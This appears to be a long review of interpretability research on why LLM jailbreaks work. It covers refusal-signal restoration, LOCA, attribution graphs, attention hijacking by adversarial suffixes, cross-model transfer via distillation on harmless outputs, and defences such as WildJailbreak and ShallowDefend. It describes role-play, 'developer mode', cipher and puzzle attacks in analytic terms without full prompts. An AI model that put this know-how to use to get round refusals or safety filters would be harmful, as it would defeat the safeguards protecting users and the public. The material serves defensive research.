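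The table also shows why refusals and harmful answers need to be counted separately. Combining the persona with the scenario led to almost the same refusal rate as combining the scenario with the suffix, but the second combination produced harmful answers 15 percentage points more often. The suffix specifies what the model should produce, which may turn a vague answer into a usable one.

### Restoring the lost signal

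To test whether the weakened signal causes the loss of refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues put it back. During role-play with a harmful request, they changed the activations at the start of the assistant's turn to

*h*′ = *h* + α(*r* − *d*)

With α = 1, this restores the average difference between harmful and harmless requests to its level without role-play. Larger values increase it beyond that level. In the opposite test, they removed the direction of *r* from plain harmful requests to see whether refusals would disappear.

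With the best settings, the repair brought Llama's refusal rate back to 100% in all four role-play scenarios and on both test sets. Removing the direction from plain requests stopped up to 97% of refusals on the Llama and Qwen 2.5 models. Results on Qwen 3 were erratic. The repair raised refusals by 100 percentage points in the historical scenario but by only 0.2 points in the military one, and removing the direction lowered refusals by at most 6 points on one of the test sets.

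The activations at the start of the answer therefore strongly influence refusal, but the repair doesn't prove that role-play works by weakening this signal. On Llama, the repair worked best with α between 1.5 and 2, which raised the signal above its normal level. An increase that large might stop an attack that works in some other way. The researchers also computed the repair from the same requests they tested it on, and reported the layer and strength that worked best.

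In a related test, the researchers computed the average effect of adding a scenario to the suffix, then subtracted it on requests not used to compute it. Harmful answers fell by 55 points on Llama and 72 on Gemma. But refusals of the matching harmless requests rose by 34 points on Llama and 87 on Gemma, so at least part of the effect was a general increase in refusals.

Activation patching was more selective. Chowdhury and colleagues ran each request on Llama with the scenario and suffix, but replaced the output of three attention heads with their output from a run without the scenario. This cut harmful answers by 56 points on 258 requests and raised refusals of the harmless twins by only 0.4 points. Groups of three random heads had no comparable effect unless they included one of the chosen heads.

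This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because the change restored refusals mainly for harmful requests. It still has weaknesses. Before the patching, only 14% of the answers to the harmless twins were useful and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so the patching had little useful behaviour to damage. The judge also labelled 31% of these answers as harmful, perhaps because they drifted into unsafe material or because the judge was wrong. Most of the 258 requests had also appeared in earlier stages of the analysis. The researchers don't know whether these heads work by changing the signal that refusal transfer measures.

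### What the two failure modes predict

The competing-objectives explanation predicts that the model still recognises the harm, because the attack works by giving it a stronger reason to comply. DAN and the role-play prompts fit this prediction, as does the finding that the suffix, the part with the most explicit instructions, had the largest individual effect.

The role-play study does not fully match the simplest version of competing objectives, in which the refusal signal stays at its normal strength but is outweighed by a stronger push towards compliance. In the study, the signal had already weakened before the answer began. If competing objectives explain this result, the competition would have to take place earlier in the model's computation, with instructions interfering with the refusal signal as it forms.

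If mismatched generalization keeps a model from recognising harm in an unfamiliar format, the harmfulness and refusal signals should both be low, as they were for CodeAttack. But base models can already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so a model might recognise harm in a kind of prompt for which it never learned to refuse. The harmfulness signal would then be high and the refusal signal low. Competing objectives predicts the same pattern, so the signals could not distinguish the two explanations in this case.

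Measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals separately can identify attacks that hide the harm, but it can't determine why models fail to refuse when they do recognise it. Role-play might work because its instructions compete with refusal, or because the safety data contained too few harmful requests in role-play. Neither explanation accounts for PAIR's results on Llama, where the harmfulness signal is low but the refusal signal is high. The studies also leave out Base64 and ciphers, and CodeAttack is the only attack they include that comes close to these.

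To tell the explanations for role-play apart, researchers would have to vary the training and measure refusal transfer in role-play settings that the training didn't include. If missing examples are the problem, refusal transfer should rise as the model trains on more refusals in role-play. Competing objectives would better explain the failure if refusal transfer fell with more instruction training while harmfulness retention stayed the same.

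## Tracing why a single attack succeeded

Averages over many attacks can hide differences between them. A model might answer a role-play prompt about violence and one about hacking for different reasons, even though both belong to the same family of attacks. Kumar and Ahuja therefore ask why a single prompt worked on a single model, setting aside the dispute over a universal mechanism. Such an explanation is easier to test because researchers can compare the jailbreak with the plain version of the same request and look for a small change that restores the refusal.

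### How LOCA searches for an explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, starts from a request the model refuses and a jailbreak version of that request that the model answers. The directions LOCA can change come from a sparse autoencoder for the layer under study.

To compare the prompts, LOCA pairs every token of the jailbreak with one in the plain request. If the request is shorter, LOCA repeats the request's activations until the lengths match. The markers that follow the user's message are identical in both prompts and are paired one to one.

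A single change takes one token of the jailbreak and sets its activations along one direction to the value at the partner token. Everything else stays as it was. With 200 tokens and 100,000 directions there are 20 million possible changes, far too many to try, so LOCA estimates the effect of each:

estimated effect = *g* × (value in the plain request − value in the jailbreak)

The slope *g* is the rate at which *D* changes as the activations move along the direction. *D* is the KL divergence between the model's first-token predictions for its answers to the plain request and to the jailbreak. If the estimate of *g* is negative, moving the activations along the direction should bring the model closer to refusing.

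Suppose a direction for harmful requests has the value 0.5 at some token of the jailbreak and 2 at that token's partner in the plain request, with a slope of −0.8. The estimated effect is −0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.2. A direction for requests about computer code has the value 1.4 in the jailbreak and 0 in the plain request, with a slope of 0.5. Its estimated effect is 0.5 × (0 − 1.4) = −0.7, so LOCA would restore the harm direction first.

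It then runs the model with that change in place, recalculates every estimate and makes the next best change. It repeats this until the model's most likely first token is the one that opened its refusal. The recalculation matters because changes can overlap. If the code direction had worked by weakening the harm signal, lowering the code direction would achieve little once the harm signal was back. On Gemma 2, LOCA did worse on every measure when Kumar and Ahuja either left out the recalculation or averaged the slopes over all tokens.

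### What the small number of changes means

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from the 10,800 attempts that Kirch and colleagues had generated, and kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. On Llama 225 pairs qualified, and on Gemma 3 they ran 140 of the 438 that did. (A caption in the paper gives the number as 50, which matches neither figure.)

| Model | Average changes needed to restore refusal | Where in the model |
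|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | Layer 10 |

The paper's headline figure of six is therefore the best case. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to this task, usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Even 12 is small compared with the number of changes in Arditi and colleagues' steering experiments, which changed the activations at every token of the prompt.

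However, "refusal" here means only that the answer begins with the right token. On Llama, about 10% of the successful jailbreaks already got an answer beginning with the same word as the refusal, often "I", so LOCA had nothing to correct. Some jailbreaks also make a model refuse and then answer anyway. Kumar and Ahuja had a judge read the full answers for 50 jailbreaks on Llama, and LOCA stopped more of them than the other methods. But they ran this check after all 20 changes, so it doesn't show that six are enough for a complete refusal.

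LOCA worked just as well when the researchers paired the tokens of the two prompts at random. They suspect this is because nearly every token of a plain harmful request carries a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may be copying a general sign of harm into the jailbreak instead of undoing the jailbreak's effect on particular tokens. Researchers could test this by taking the replacement values from a different harmful request. If those values restored refusal equally well, researchers would learn little from the changes about why this request got through.

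Where LOCA makes changes depends on the layer. At layer 3 of Llama, it mostly picks tokens in the user's text, and picks words about as often as punctuation. At layer 7 it doesn't strongly favour either the text or the markers after it. By layer 15 it leans towards the markers and picks punctuation almost exclusively, partly because the markers themselves count as punctuation. Gemma 2 follows much the same pattern. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal partly forms at the markers, and suggests that earlier layers collect the relevant information from the text.

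### One jailbreak at two depths

Kumar and Ahuja work through one explanation in detail. The request was for help acquiring firearms illegally, and the jailbreak told Llama it was running in a privileged mode for developers. A program had evolved the jailbreak from handwritten role-play.

At layer 11, two changes were enough to make the model's prediction almost the same as for the plain request. The first, at the marker that introduces the assistant's turn, strengthened a direction that is normally active after harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the user's text, weakened a direction that is most active on requests to write code. *D* was 0.77 after the first change and 0.04 after the second. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a sign of harm and also made the request resemble a harmless programming task.

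At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and they make much less sense. The first weakened a direction with no clear meaning, at a word in an instruction telling the model to make up anything it didn't know. Of the next three, one weakened a direction for text about newsletters and website cookies, and two weakened a direction for full stops in descriptions of chemical companies, each at a different token. The last strengthened a direction that is usually active on harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misread that direction.

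So the same attack has two explanations, only one of which is readable. Both sets of changes restore the refusal, so restoring it doesn't show whether the readable explanation is correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the general point that an intervention can work without matching how the unmodified model computes its answer.

Researchers could test the programming account by giving the privileged mode an unrelated name. If the model answered partly because "developer" suggested code, the code direction should then be less active, and the attack should succeed less often. LOCA makes the best available change at each step, so the set of directions it finds may not be the smallest possible or the only one. Running it again with those directions excluded would show whether a quite different explanation works equally well.

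### A request the model understood too late

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) follows an attack forwards through the model instead of searching for changes that undo it. The researchers drew attribution graphs, which map how a model arrives at a single token. Each point is an active feature, and each arrow shows the estimated contribution of one feature to another. The features come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what part of a layer computes.

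The attack prompt hid the name of a weapon in a letter puzzle and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve the puzzle and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the word, began giving instructions, and refused only when it reached the next sentence.

According to the graphs, separate groups of features each worked out part of the word, and the parts came together only in the output. Until it wrote the word, the model therefore had no internal representation of the whole request that could have triggered a refusal. Features linked to dangerous requests became active once the word was in the answer, but by then the model had started a sentence. Features that favour following the instruction and finishing a grammatical sentence outweighed them until the sentence ended.

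This answer seems to involve both causes Wei and colleagues proposed. The request's unfamiliar form kept the model from refusing at the start, as in mismatched generalization, and the pressure to continue then delayed the refusal, as in competing objectives. Labelling the prompt with only one cause would leave out part of the explanation. The case also differs from a purely shallow refusal, because the model recovered partway through.

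The analysis covers one prompt on a model from 2024. The graphs describe an approximation of that model, though the researchers checked their main claims by altering features in the original. They report that such graphs gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Rerouted paths

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* uses similar graphs to look for a pattern across 30 attacks on Llama-2 7B. For each attack, the researchers compared the graph with that of a harmless prompt and calculated four measures of how they differed. To measure rerouting, they multiplied the strengths of the arrows along a path to get a total *A*, then computed

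|*A*(attack) − *A*(harmless prompt)| / *A*(harmless prompt)

and averaged this over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph.

| Measure | Correlation with success | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting of paths | 0.461 | 0.010 |
| Overall difference between the graphs | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| New features under attack | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Suppression of safety features | −0.127 | 0.503 |

The study concludes that in successful jailbreaks, the computation bypasses the model's safety features instead of switching them off. Testing four measures gave four chances to find a correlation by luck. The simplest correction multiplies *p* by four, which gives 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

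The sample is a bigger problem, because only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded. The researchers judged success from the first ten tokens of each answer, and one of the four successes began with the model describing itself as responsible and ethical. They say its longer answers went on to include technical content, but relabelling even one case could change the result considerably.

The correlation also depends on which layers the graphs cover. It came from the first six layers, and when the researchers extended the graphs to the first sixteen, it fell to 0.213 (*p* = 0.258). They attribute the drop to the later layers, where the transcoders reproduce the model's computation poorly. But they also report that the transcoders for two of the original six layers capture only 21% and 44% of the variation. When they ran the method on 500 further pairs, the rerouting measure was zero for every pair,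 because the harmless and attacking prompts were so different that their graphs shared no paths.

The experiment could hardly have detected suppression of safety features. It compared the attacks with harmless questions about subjects such as cooking or photosynthesis, which shouldn't activate safety features, so there would be no activity to suppress. In one pair that the researchers examined closely, the suppressed features seemed to concern recipes. A fair test would compare each attack with the plain harmful request, as LOCA does.

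One pattern may still be worth following up. Eleven of the prompts led from an innocent topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. These included all four successes, which had the four highest rerouting scores in the group. That would happen by chance once in 330 times, but the researchers defined the group after seeing the results, so they would need new prompts to confirm the pattern.

### Where the model's attention goes

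Researchers can also trace a model's attention heads to see which part of a prompt feeds into the start of the answer. Arditi and colleagues had seen attention shift from the request to the suffix in one attack on one small model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tests this idea with 1,200 suffixes that a search had found for Gemma 2 2B. It pairs them with 741 harmful requests, which gives nearly 900,000 prompts.

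The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Cutting the link to the markers just before the answer nearly always made the attack fail. Cutting the other links had much less effect. When the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the answer themselves, cutting the link to the markers still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so the attacks did not fail only because the suffix no longer produced such an opening.

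To measure how strongly a suffix acts on the last marker, they divided up what attention adds to the activations there. If *y* is the total and *s* the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

(*s* · *y*) / (*y* · *y*)

For example, if *y* = (4, 0) and *s* = (3, 1), the share is 12/16 = 0.75. On average, the suffixes found by search had over 1.5 times the influence of other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply. Suffixes with more influence tended to work on more requests, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes.

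To limit the influence, the researchers reduced the strongest 1% of the attention signals from the user's text to a tenth of their size. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, while scores on two tests of usefulness dropped by at most about two percentage points. This experiment supports the proposed cause for this family of attacks. The cause doesn't seem to apply equally to all families, since handwritten instructions can also work as jailbreaks but had much less of this influence.

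In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) claim more broadly that attacks draw a model's attention away from the harmful words in a request. They measured the ratio of the attention those words receive within an attack to the attention they receive alone. They tested 100 harmful requests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three kinds of attack: suffixes found by search, role-play prompts evolved by a program, and prompts filled with examples of compliance. During the suffix search on Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

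The other attacks have no comparable sequence from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues created one by replacing varying amounts of each finished attack, from all of it to none, with a meaningless placeholder. As more of the real attack remained, it succeeded more often and the harmful words received less attention.

Attention to a request can also drop without a jailbreak, though. A head's attention weights across all tokens add up to 1, so any nearby text that draws attention leaves less for the request, and real sentences draw more than placeholders do. The missing control is a harmless story of the same length wrapped around the same request. If that story lowered the ratio as much as the attacks did but the model still refused, the drop could not explain why the attacks succeed.

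Hu and colleagues also built a defence that concentrates each head's attention on fewer tokens, which made attacks less successful. This result supports their explanation only if the defence works by directing attention back to the harmful words. They acknowledge that it might instead fix attention so firmly on the surrounding text that the model misses the harmful request and writes something irrelevant.

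### Seven attacks and two attention heads

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, combines measurements of a model's activations with measurements of individual attention heads. They applied seven attacks to five models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. For each model, they trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and found which words the probe's direction promotes, such as "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" at the other. They looked for the heads that contribute most to those words. In Llama-2 7B, one head stood out for refusal and another for agreement.

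He and colleagues report that every attack weakens the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head, but their figures for Llama-2 7B are less uniform. In this selection, a value of 1 means normal activity, measured on harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
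| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Suffix found by search | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Automatic rewriting (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stories nested inside stories | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Role-play evolved by a program | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Templates mutated by a program | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The suffix and PAIR raise the agreement head's activity and leave the refusal head's unchanged. The evolved role-play and the mutated templates mainly lower the refusal head's activity and barely change the agreement head's. Nested stories lower refusal activity and raise agreement activity. Averaging over these attacks would produce a pattern that most of them don't follow.

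The study's main result is that, across prompts, the more the heads shifted towards agreement, the more likely the probe was to classify the prompt as safe. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. He and colleagues treat this as a link between two levels of explanation, but some correlation was almost certain because they chose the heads using words taken from the probe's own direction, and the heads' output feeds into the activations that the probe reads. They also didn't change the heads' activity, so their results can't show that these shifts cause the jailbreaks.

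Their most useful observation comes from following the heads token by token. In one role-play attack, the refusal head was active at the start and the model apologized, but then the head's activity faded and the model gave the harmful answer. A method that looks only at the first token, such as LOCA, would count this attack as a failure.

### From single cases to a general explanation

If the same few features kept appearing in explanations of single attacks, those explanations would together provide a general lesson. Kumar and Ahuja combined their results only by position, counting which tokens LOCA had changed, and interpreted the directions for just one jailbreak. Counting which directions recur across their hundreds of pairs would be a natural next step.

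Assogba and colleagues instead selected features that change consistently across many jailbreaks. They inspected the 25 most important in Llama 3.1 8B, and all were weaker under attack. Only six were active on any of the jailbreak prompts used to select them. This suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features the plain request would have activated, rather than by activating new ones. LOCA's case study only partly fits this, because one of its two changes reversed something the jailbreak had added, a resemblance to a request for code. Assogba and colleagues also found individual features hard to interpret, so even a list of features shared by many attacks might not be a usable explanation.

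Some directions probably make a model refuse any prompt, so a feature could recur across jailbreaks because restoring it produces a refusal, even if its suppression isn't why the attacks succeeded. To identify these directions, researchers could run LOCA on harmless requests that the model answers, again using a refused request as the target. Directions that appear as often there as they do for jailbreaks cause refusal regardless of the prompt. Directions that recur only for jailbreaks would be better candidates for a shared cause, and researchers could then test whether restoring them stops an attack family left out of the count.

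## Why the same attack works on different models

Even a complete explanation of one jailbreak might describe only a quirk of one model. Researchers can check this by testing whether the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on models it wasn't made for. An attack that exploits an accident of one model's training should fail on other developers' models, so if it works on them too, the models must share some weakness. In one contest, for example, a participant's template succeeded on nine models. The shared weakness might come from the way models represent text, the data used to train them to refuse, or their training to follow instructions.

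### Predicting transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers per prompt from each model. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1.

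A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over ten answers, and its success is its highest score. If the model refuses nine times and gives one answer that scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so a researcher who sampled only one answer could easily have misjudged the prompt.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicts whether it breaks the other, the target. They counted a prompt as breaking the target if its best score was at least 0.5. Their measure is the probability that a random prompt that breaks the target is stronger on the source than a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. They used each model in turn as the source and averaged the two results. Even when the value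 is high, most of the prompts may fail to break the target.

### Measuring whether two models represent text alike

Researchers can't compare two models' activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of activations per token and use them differently. Angell and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Each of these pairings is a link, and the similarity of two models is

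(links found in both models) / (links found in at least one)

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | Recipe for cake | Poem about bread |
| Recipe for cake | Recipe for bread | Recipe for bread |
| Poem about bread | Poem about the sea | Recipe for bread |
| Poem about the sea | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |

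Model A groups the prompts by type of text, while model B pairs the two prompts about bread. The cake recipe has the same neighbour in both models, and so does the sea poem. Together the models have six distinct links, two of which they share, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. In the real test, two models with unrelated neighbours would score about 0.005, and Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

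No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Dissimilar pairs showed both weak and strong transfer, so high similarity may be enough for transfer but isn't necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the models are that large. They form 15 pairs, and in four of those both models come from the same developer.

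In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) noted that models from the same family tend to be more similar, perhaps because developers train them on the same data or on one another's outputs. Such models probably also had similar safety training, so the correlation between model similarity and transfer can't show which of these factors causes attacks to transfer. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the correlation look stronger than it is.

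### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B to imitate Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B.

Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Training on harmless answers alone tends to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student had written before the training. Similarity rose in all three pairs. It rose most for Gemma and Qwen, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, up from about 44. The prompts used to measure similarity came from the same set as the training instructions,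 so similarity may have risen less on unfamiliar prompts.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs, even though the students saw only the teacher's harmless answers. If they had been trained on the teacher's answers to jailbreaks, they would have learned directly which jailbreaks work. Because harmless answers are enough, an attacker could collect them from a company's model without sending it a single suspicious request.

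It's less clear that greater similarity caused the improvement. The teacher doesn't change during distillation, so the 10,329 prompts keep the same success scores on it. Transfer here means the average success score on the teacher of the prompts that are strong on the student, so it can rise only if the set of strong prompts changes. Suppose three prompts are strong on the student at first, and they score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 on the teacher, an average of 0.47. If the student learns to resist the third prompt, the average rises to 0.65. The student may have become more like its teacher, or it may have become harder to break in general, so that only attacks that work on almost any model still count as strong.

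Angell and colleagues also used a search program to make new suffixes for each student before and after distillation. The suffixes made after distillation worked better on the teachers than those made before. They report that the gain was marginal for the smallest models but around 50% or more for the larger ones.

Transfer may also depend on how hard each model is to jailbreak. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama. Llama was the harder of the two to jailbreak, so a suffix that succeeds against it may be more likely to work on other models. Qwen may also just be an easier target. The similarity between the two models can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both directions.

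A good control would be to distil from a third model and test whether transfer to the original teacher rises as much. If it did, the increase would come from the extra training rather than from resemblance to the teacher.

A student model can apparently pick up resistance to an attack from its teacher, as well as weakness. Angell reported that the role-play prompt AIM worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it resisted AIM much better. A listener asked whether training on any teacher's answers might have had this effect, and Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell. The refusals mixed into the training data might also be responsible. Researchers could test whether the teacher matters by training Qwen on harmless answers from the Gemma 2 models, which are also vulnerable to AIM. If Qwen still answered AIM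 after that, the resistance Angell saw probably came from Llama.

### Personas and ciphers

Persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues (2026) use "persona" broadly, for prompts that set up a hypothetical situation, appeal to authority or otherwise rewrite the request to make helping seem acceptable. They suggest that such attacks exploit representations of natural language that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models.

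Differences in ability could produce the same pattern. A cipher attack can't transfer to a model that can't read the cipher, and the 20 models range from very small to fairly large. In one of Angell's examples, a model misread a request with its vowels removed and gave harmless advice about logging in to another computer. The judge gives such answers low scores, so an attack can fail to transfer even when the model doesn't refuse. To separate refusal from inability, researchers could compare only models that can answer harmless questions in the same cipher.

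Persona attacks also succeed more often overall. Suppose a persona prompt has a 40% chance of breaking any given model, a cipher prompt has a 5% chance, and success on one model is independent of success on another. Persona prompts would still transfer more often, at 40% compared with 5%, but only because they succeed more often on every model. A fairer test would measure how much more likely an attack is to break the target model when it has already broken the source model.

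Some natural-language attacks exploit weaknesses that only some models have. AIM worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* reports that models also differ markedly in which kinds of persuasion work on them. The strategies had much the same order of effectiveness on Vicuna, a model built from a Llama model, as on Llama 2, but quite a different order on Llama 3. So whether the same kinds of persuasion work on two models may depend more on a common ancestor than on a common developer.

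### Is the flaw in the representations?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a flaw in how models represent text, and not merely because safety training fails to generalize. Their results make it less likely that most jailbreaks exploit quirks of a single model, but the rest of the conclusion is harder to support.

At the talk, a listener pointed out that a Llama model would represent ordinary prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different requests. Similar representations of harmless text therefore don't guarantee that two models will refuse the same requests. Angell agreed that such counterexamples are possible, but argued that the correlation between similarity on harmless prompts and attack transfer is more impressive because that similarity is a weak measure.

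Shared representations and mismatched generalization may also be parts of one explanation, although the conclusion presents them as rivals. Suppose two models both represent a role-play prompt as close to fiction and far from plain requests about crime. If developers train both to refuse only the plain requests, neither may learn to refuse the role-play. The attack would then work because of mismatched generalization and transfer because the models represent text similarly. Angell gave a similar account in the talk, describing jailbreaks as exploiting a lack of generalization and suggesting that several mechanisms may be involved.

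Developers try to prevent many of the same harms and can draw on the same public examples of refusals, so their safety data may be similar and leave the same gaps in their models. But vulnerabilities still varied among the 150 small models to which Chang and colleagues gave identical safety data. Of the prompts that broke one model in at least nine attempts out of ten, 75.0% broke a second safety-trained copy of the same pretrained model just as reliably. The figure was 60.9% for a model pretrained separately on the same data, and 58.7% for one pretrained on different data.

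Models trained on identical safety data can still have different weaknesses. Even repeating a pretraining run with the same initial weights and data order didn't closely reproduce the original model's weaknesses. Copies of one pretrained model shared more weaknesses, which supports Angell and colleagues, since such copies should also represent text most similarly. But more than half of the reliable jailbreaks carried over between models with different pretraining data, perhaps partly because those models shared safety data. Chang and colleagues repeated some of the training with other public safety data and found that sharing a pretrained model mattered just as much. To measure the effect of safety data, researchers would have to compare copies of one pretrained model that learned to refuse from different data.

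**Training on other models' outputs.** The distillation experiment suggests that harmless answers can carry weaknesses from one model to another. Developers often train on answers that other models wrote, so some attacks may transfer because one model inherited another's weaknesses. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* recounts an early case that fits this idea. Suffixes made for Vicuna and Guanaco, two open models, succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations that people had with ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5 was also the weakest of the three targets, so its resemblance to Vicuna may not be the main reason the suffixes worked more often on it.

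If models resemble one another because they learned from one another, an attack that works on ten of them may be evidence that one mistake spread, rather than that ten developers made it independently. The attack could still exploit a flaw in representations the models share.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that text attacks transfer because models learn to give similar outputs for the same text, even if they represent that text differently. For example, one model might represent each prompt as two numbers and add them to get its output. A second model might make the second number ten times as large but give it a tenth of the weight. The two models always produce the same output, so every text attack transfers perfectly. If the first model places three prompts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the first prompt's nearest neighbour is the third.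 The second model places the third prompt at (0, 5), so the first prompt's nearest neighbour is now the second. The neighbour measure would therefore rate the models as less similar, although they behave identically. This could explain why some dissimilar pairs in Angell and colleagues' study showed strong transfer.

Gupta and colleagues also made attacks that change a model's internal representations instead of its input text. These attacks jailbroke the language models they were made for but mostly failed on others, except where the models' representations lined up closely.

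All chat models learn to follow instructions, including requests to take on a role, which many persona attacks exploit. Angell suggested that these attacks set a model's helpfulness against its harmlessness, much like competing objectives. Training a student on a teacher's harmless answers also teaches it to follow instructions the way the teacher does. That alone could make attacks transfer better between them, and the rise in similarity between their representations could be only a side effect. To test this, researchers could train two students on the same answers and penalise one of them whenever its representations move closer to the teacher's. If transfer rose equally for both, similar representations would not be the cause.

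### Closed frontier models

The models Angell and colleagues studied all date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The similarity measure requires access to activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models. All three teachers in the distillation experiment were open models, so the experiment doesn't show whether harmless answers from a current closed model would reveal its weaknesses. Larger models showed bigger gains, but the three pairs differ in family as well as size, so they provide little basis for extending the trend to much larger models.

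The early success of suffixes on GPT-4 and Claude 1 is a poor guide to how well they work on current models. Angell said that most models now refuse prompts with such suffixes, and that the suffixes transfer less well than the original research suggested. Companies can also run separate filters on prompts and answers, so an attack might work on a closed model and still fail against the product built on it. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters because an attacker can copy some of a model's weaknesses by training another model on its harmless answers, a process called distillation, but can't copy the filters this way.

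## Whether training on the lessons stops new attacks

If an explanation of jailbreaks is right, developers should be able to use it to train a model to resist attacks left out of the training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed the past-tense weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding a small share of refusals to its training data, but they tested the fix only on more past-tense questions. Testing a broader explanation would require other attacks that were held out of the training.

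A model trained on the lessons may resist new attacks only because it has become more likely to refuse requests in general. To credit the lessons for the improvement, researchers have to compare the model with one trained on the same data in the ordinary way, and check that it still answers harmless requests.

### Training on tactics from chat logs

The most direct way to use a collection of jailbreaks is to turn it into training data. After mining tactics from chat logs, the WildTeaming researchers had a language model rewrite plain harmful requests using several tactics at a time. Filters removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with four kinds of prompt:

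- plain harmful requests
- harmful requests disguised with the mined tactics
- harmless requests that resemble harmful ones
- harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak

The dataset draws on the lesson of mismatched generalization, since the researchers argue that public safety data contains too few jailbreaks. They found about two jailbreak tactics per prompt in samples from three public datasets, compared with six in the chat logs.

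*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that as more of WildJailbreak was mixed into a general fine-tuning set, models gradually became better at handling both plain and disguised requests, without losing general ability as measured by more than 15 other tests. The best balance between safety and avoiding over-refusal required all four kinds of prompt.

Training on plain requests alone also made models safer against disguised ones, and vice versa, but training on both worked best. So some of the protection extends to prompts unlike the training examples. The models may have become better at recognizing harm, or just more ready to refuse.

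A prompt with new wording is not a held-out attack if its tactics come from the same list used in training. But the researchers chose which tactics went into each prompt, so they could run a stricter test. For example, they could remove every training prompt with a fictional setting and then attack the model with fictional settings. Repeating this for each group of tactics would show which tactics a model resists only after seeing examples.

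### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* also trains on examples of attacks, but it targets shallow alignment, in which a model's safety depends mostly on the first few words of its reply. Qi and colleagues responded to that weakness by training models to recover from bad openings. *ShallowDefend* instead trains the model to make the safety decision before it starts the reply. The model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label, "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply.

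The model learns this by reinforcement learning. Each training conversation is built from a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so a program can check the model's label without a judge. The reward is 1 if the final label is correct and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. If no reply were required, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. In another version, a judge scores the reply, and the model can also choose a third label for steering the user towards something safe.

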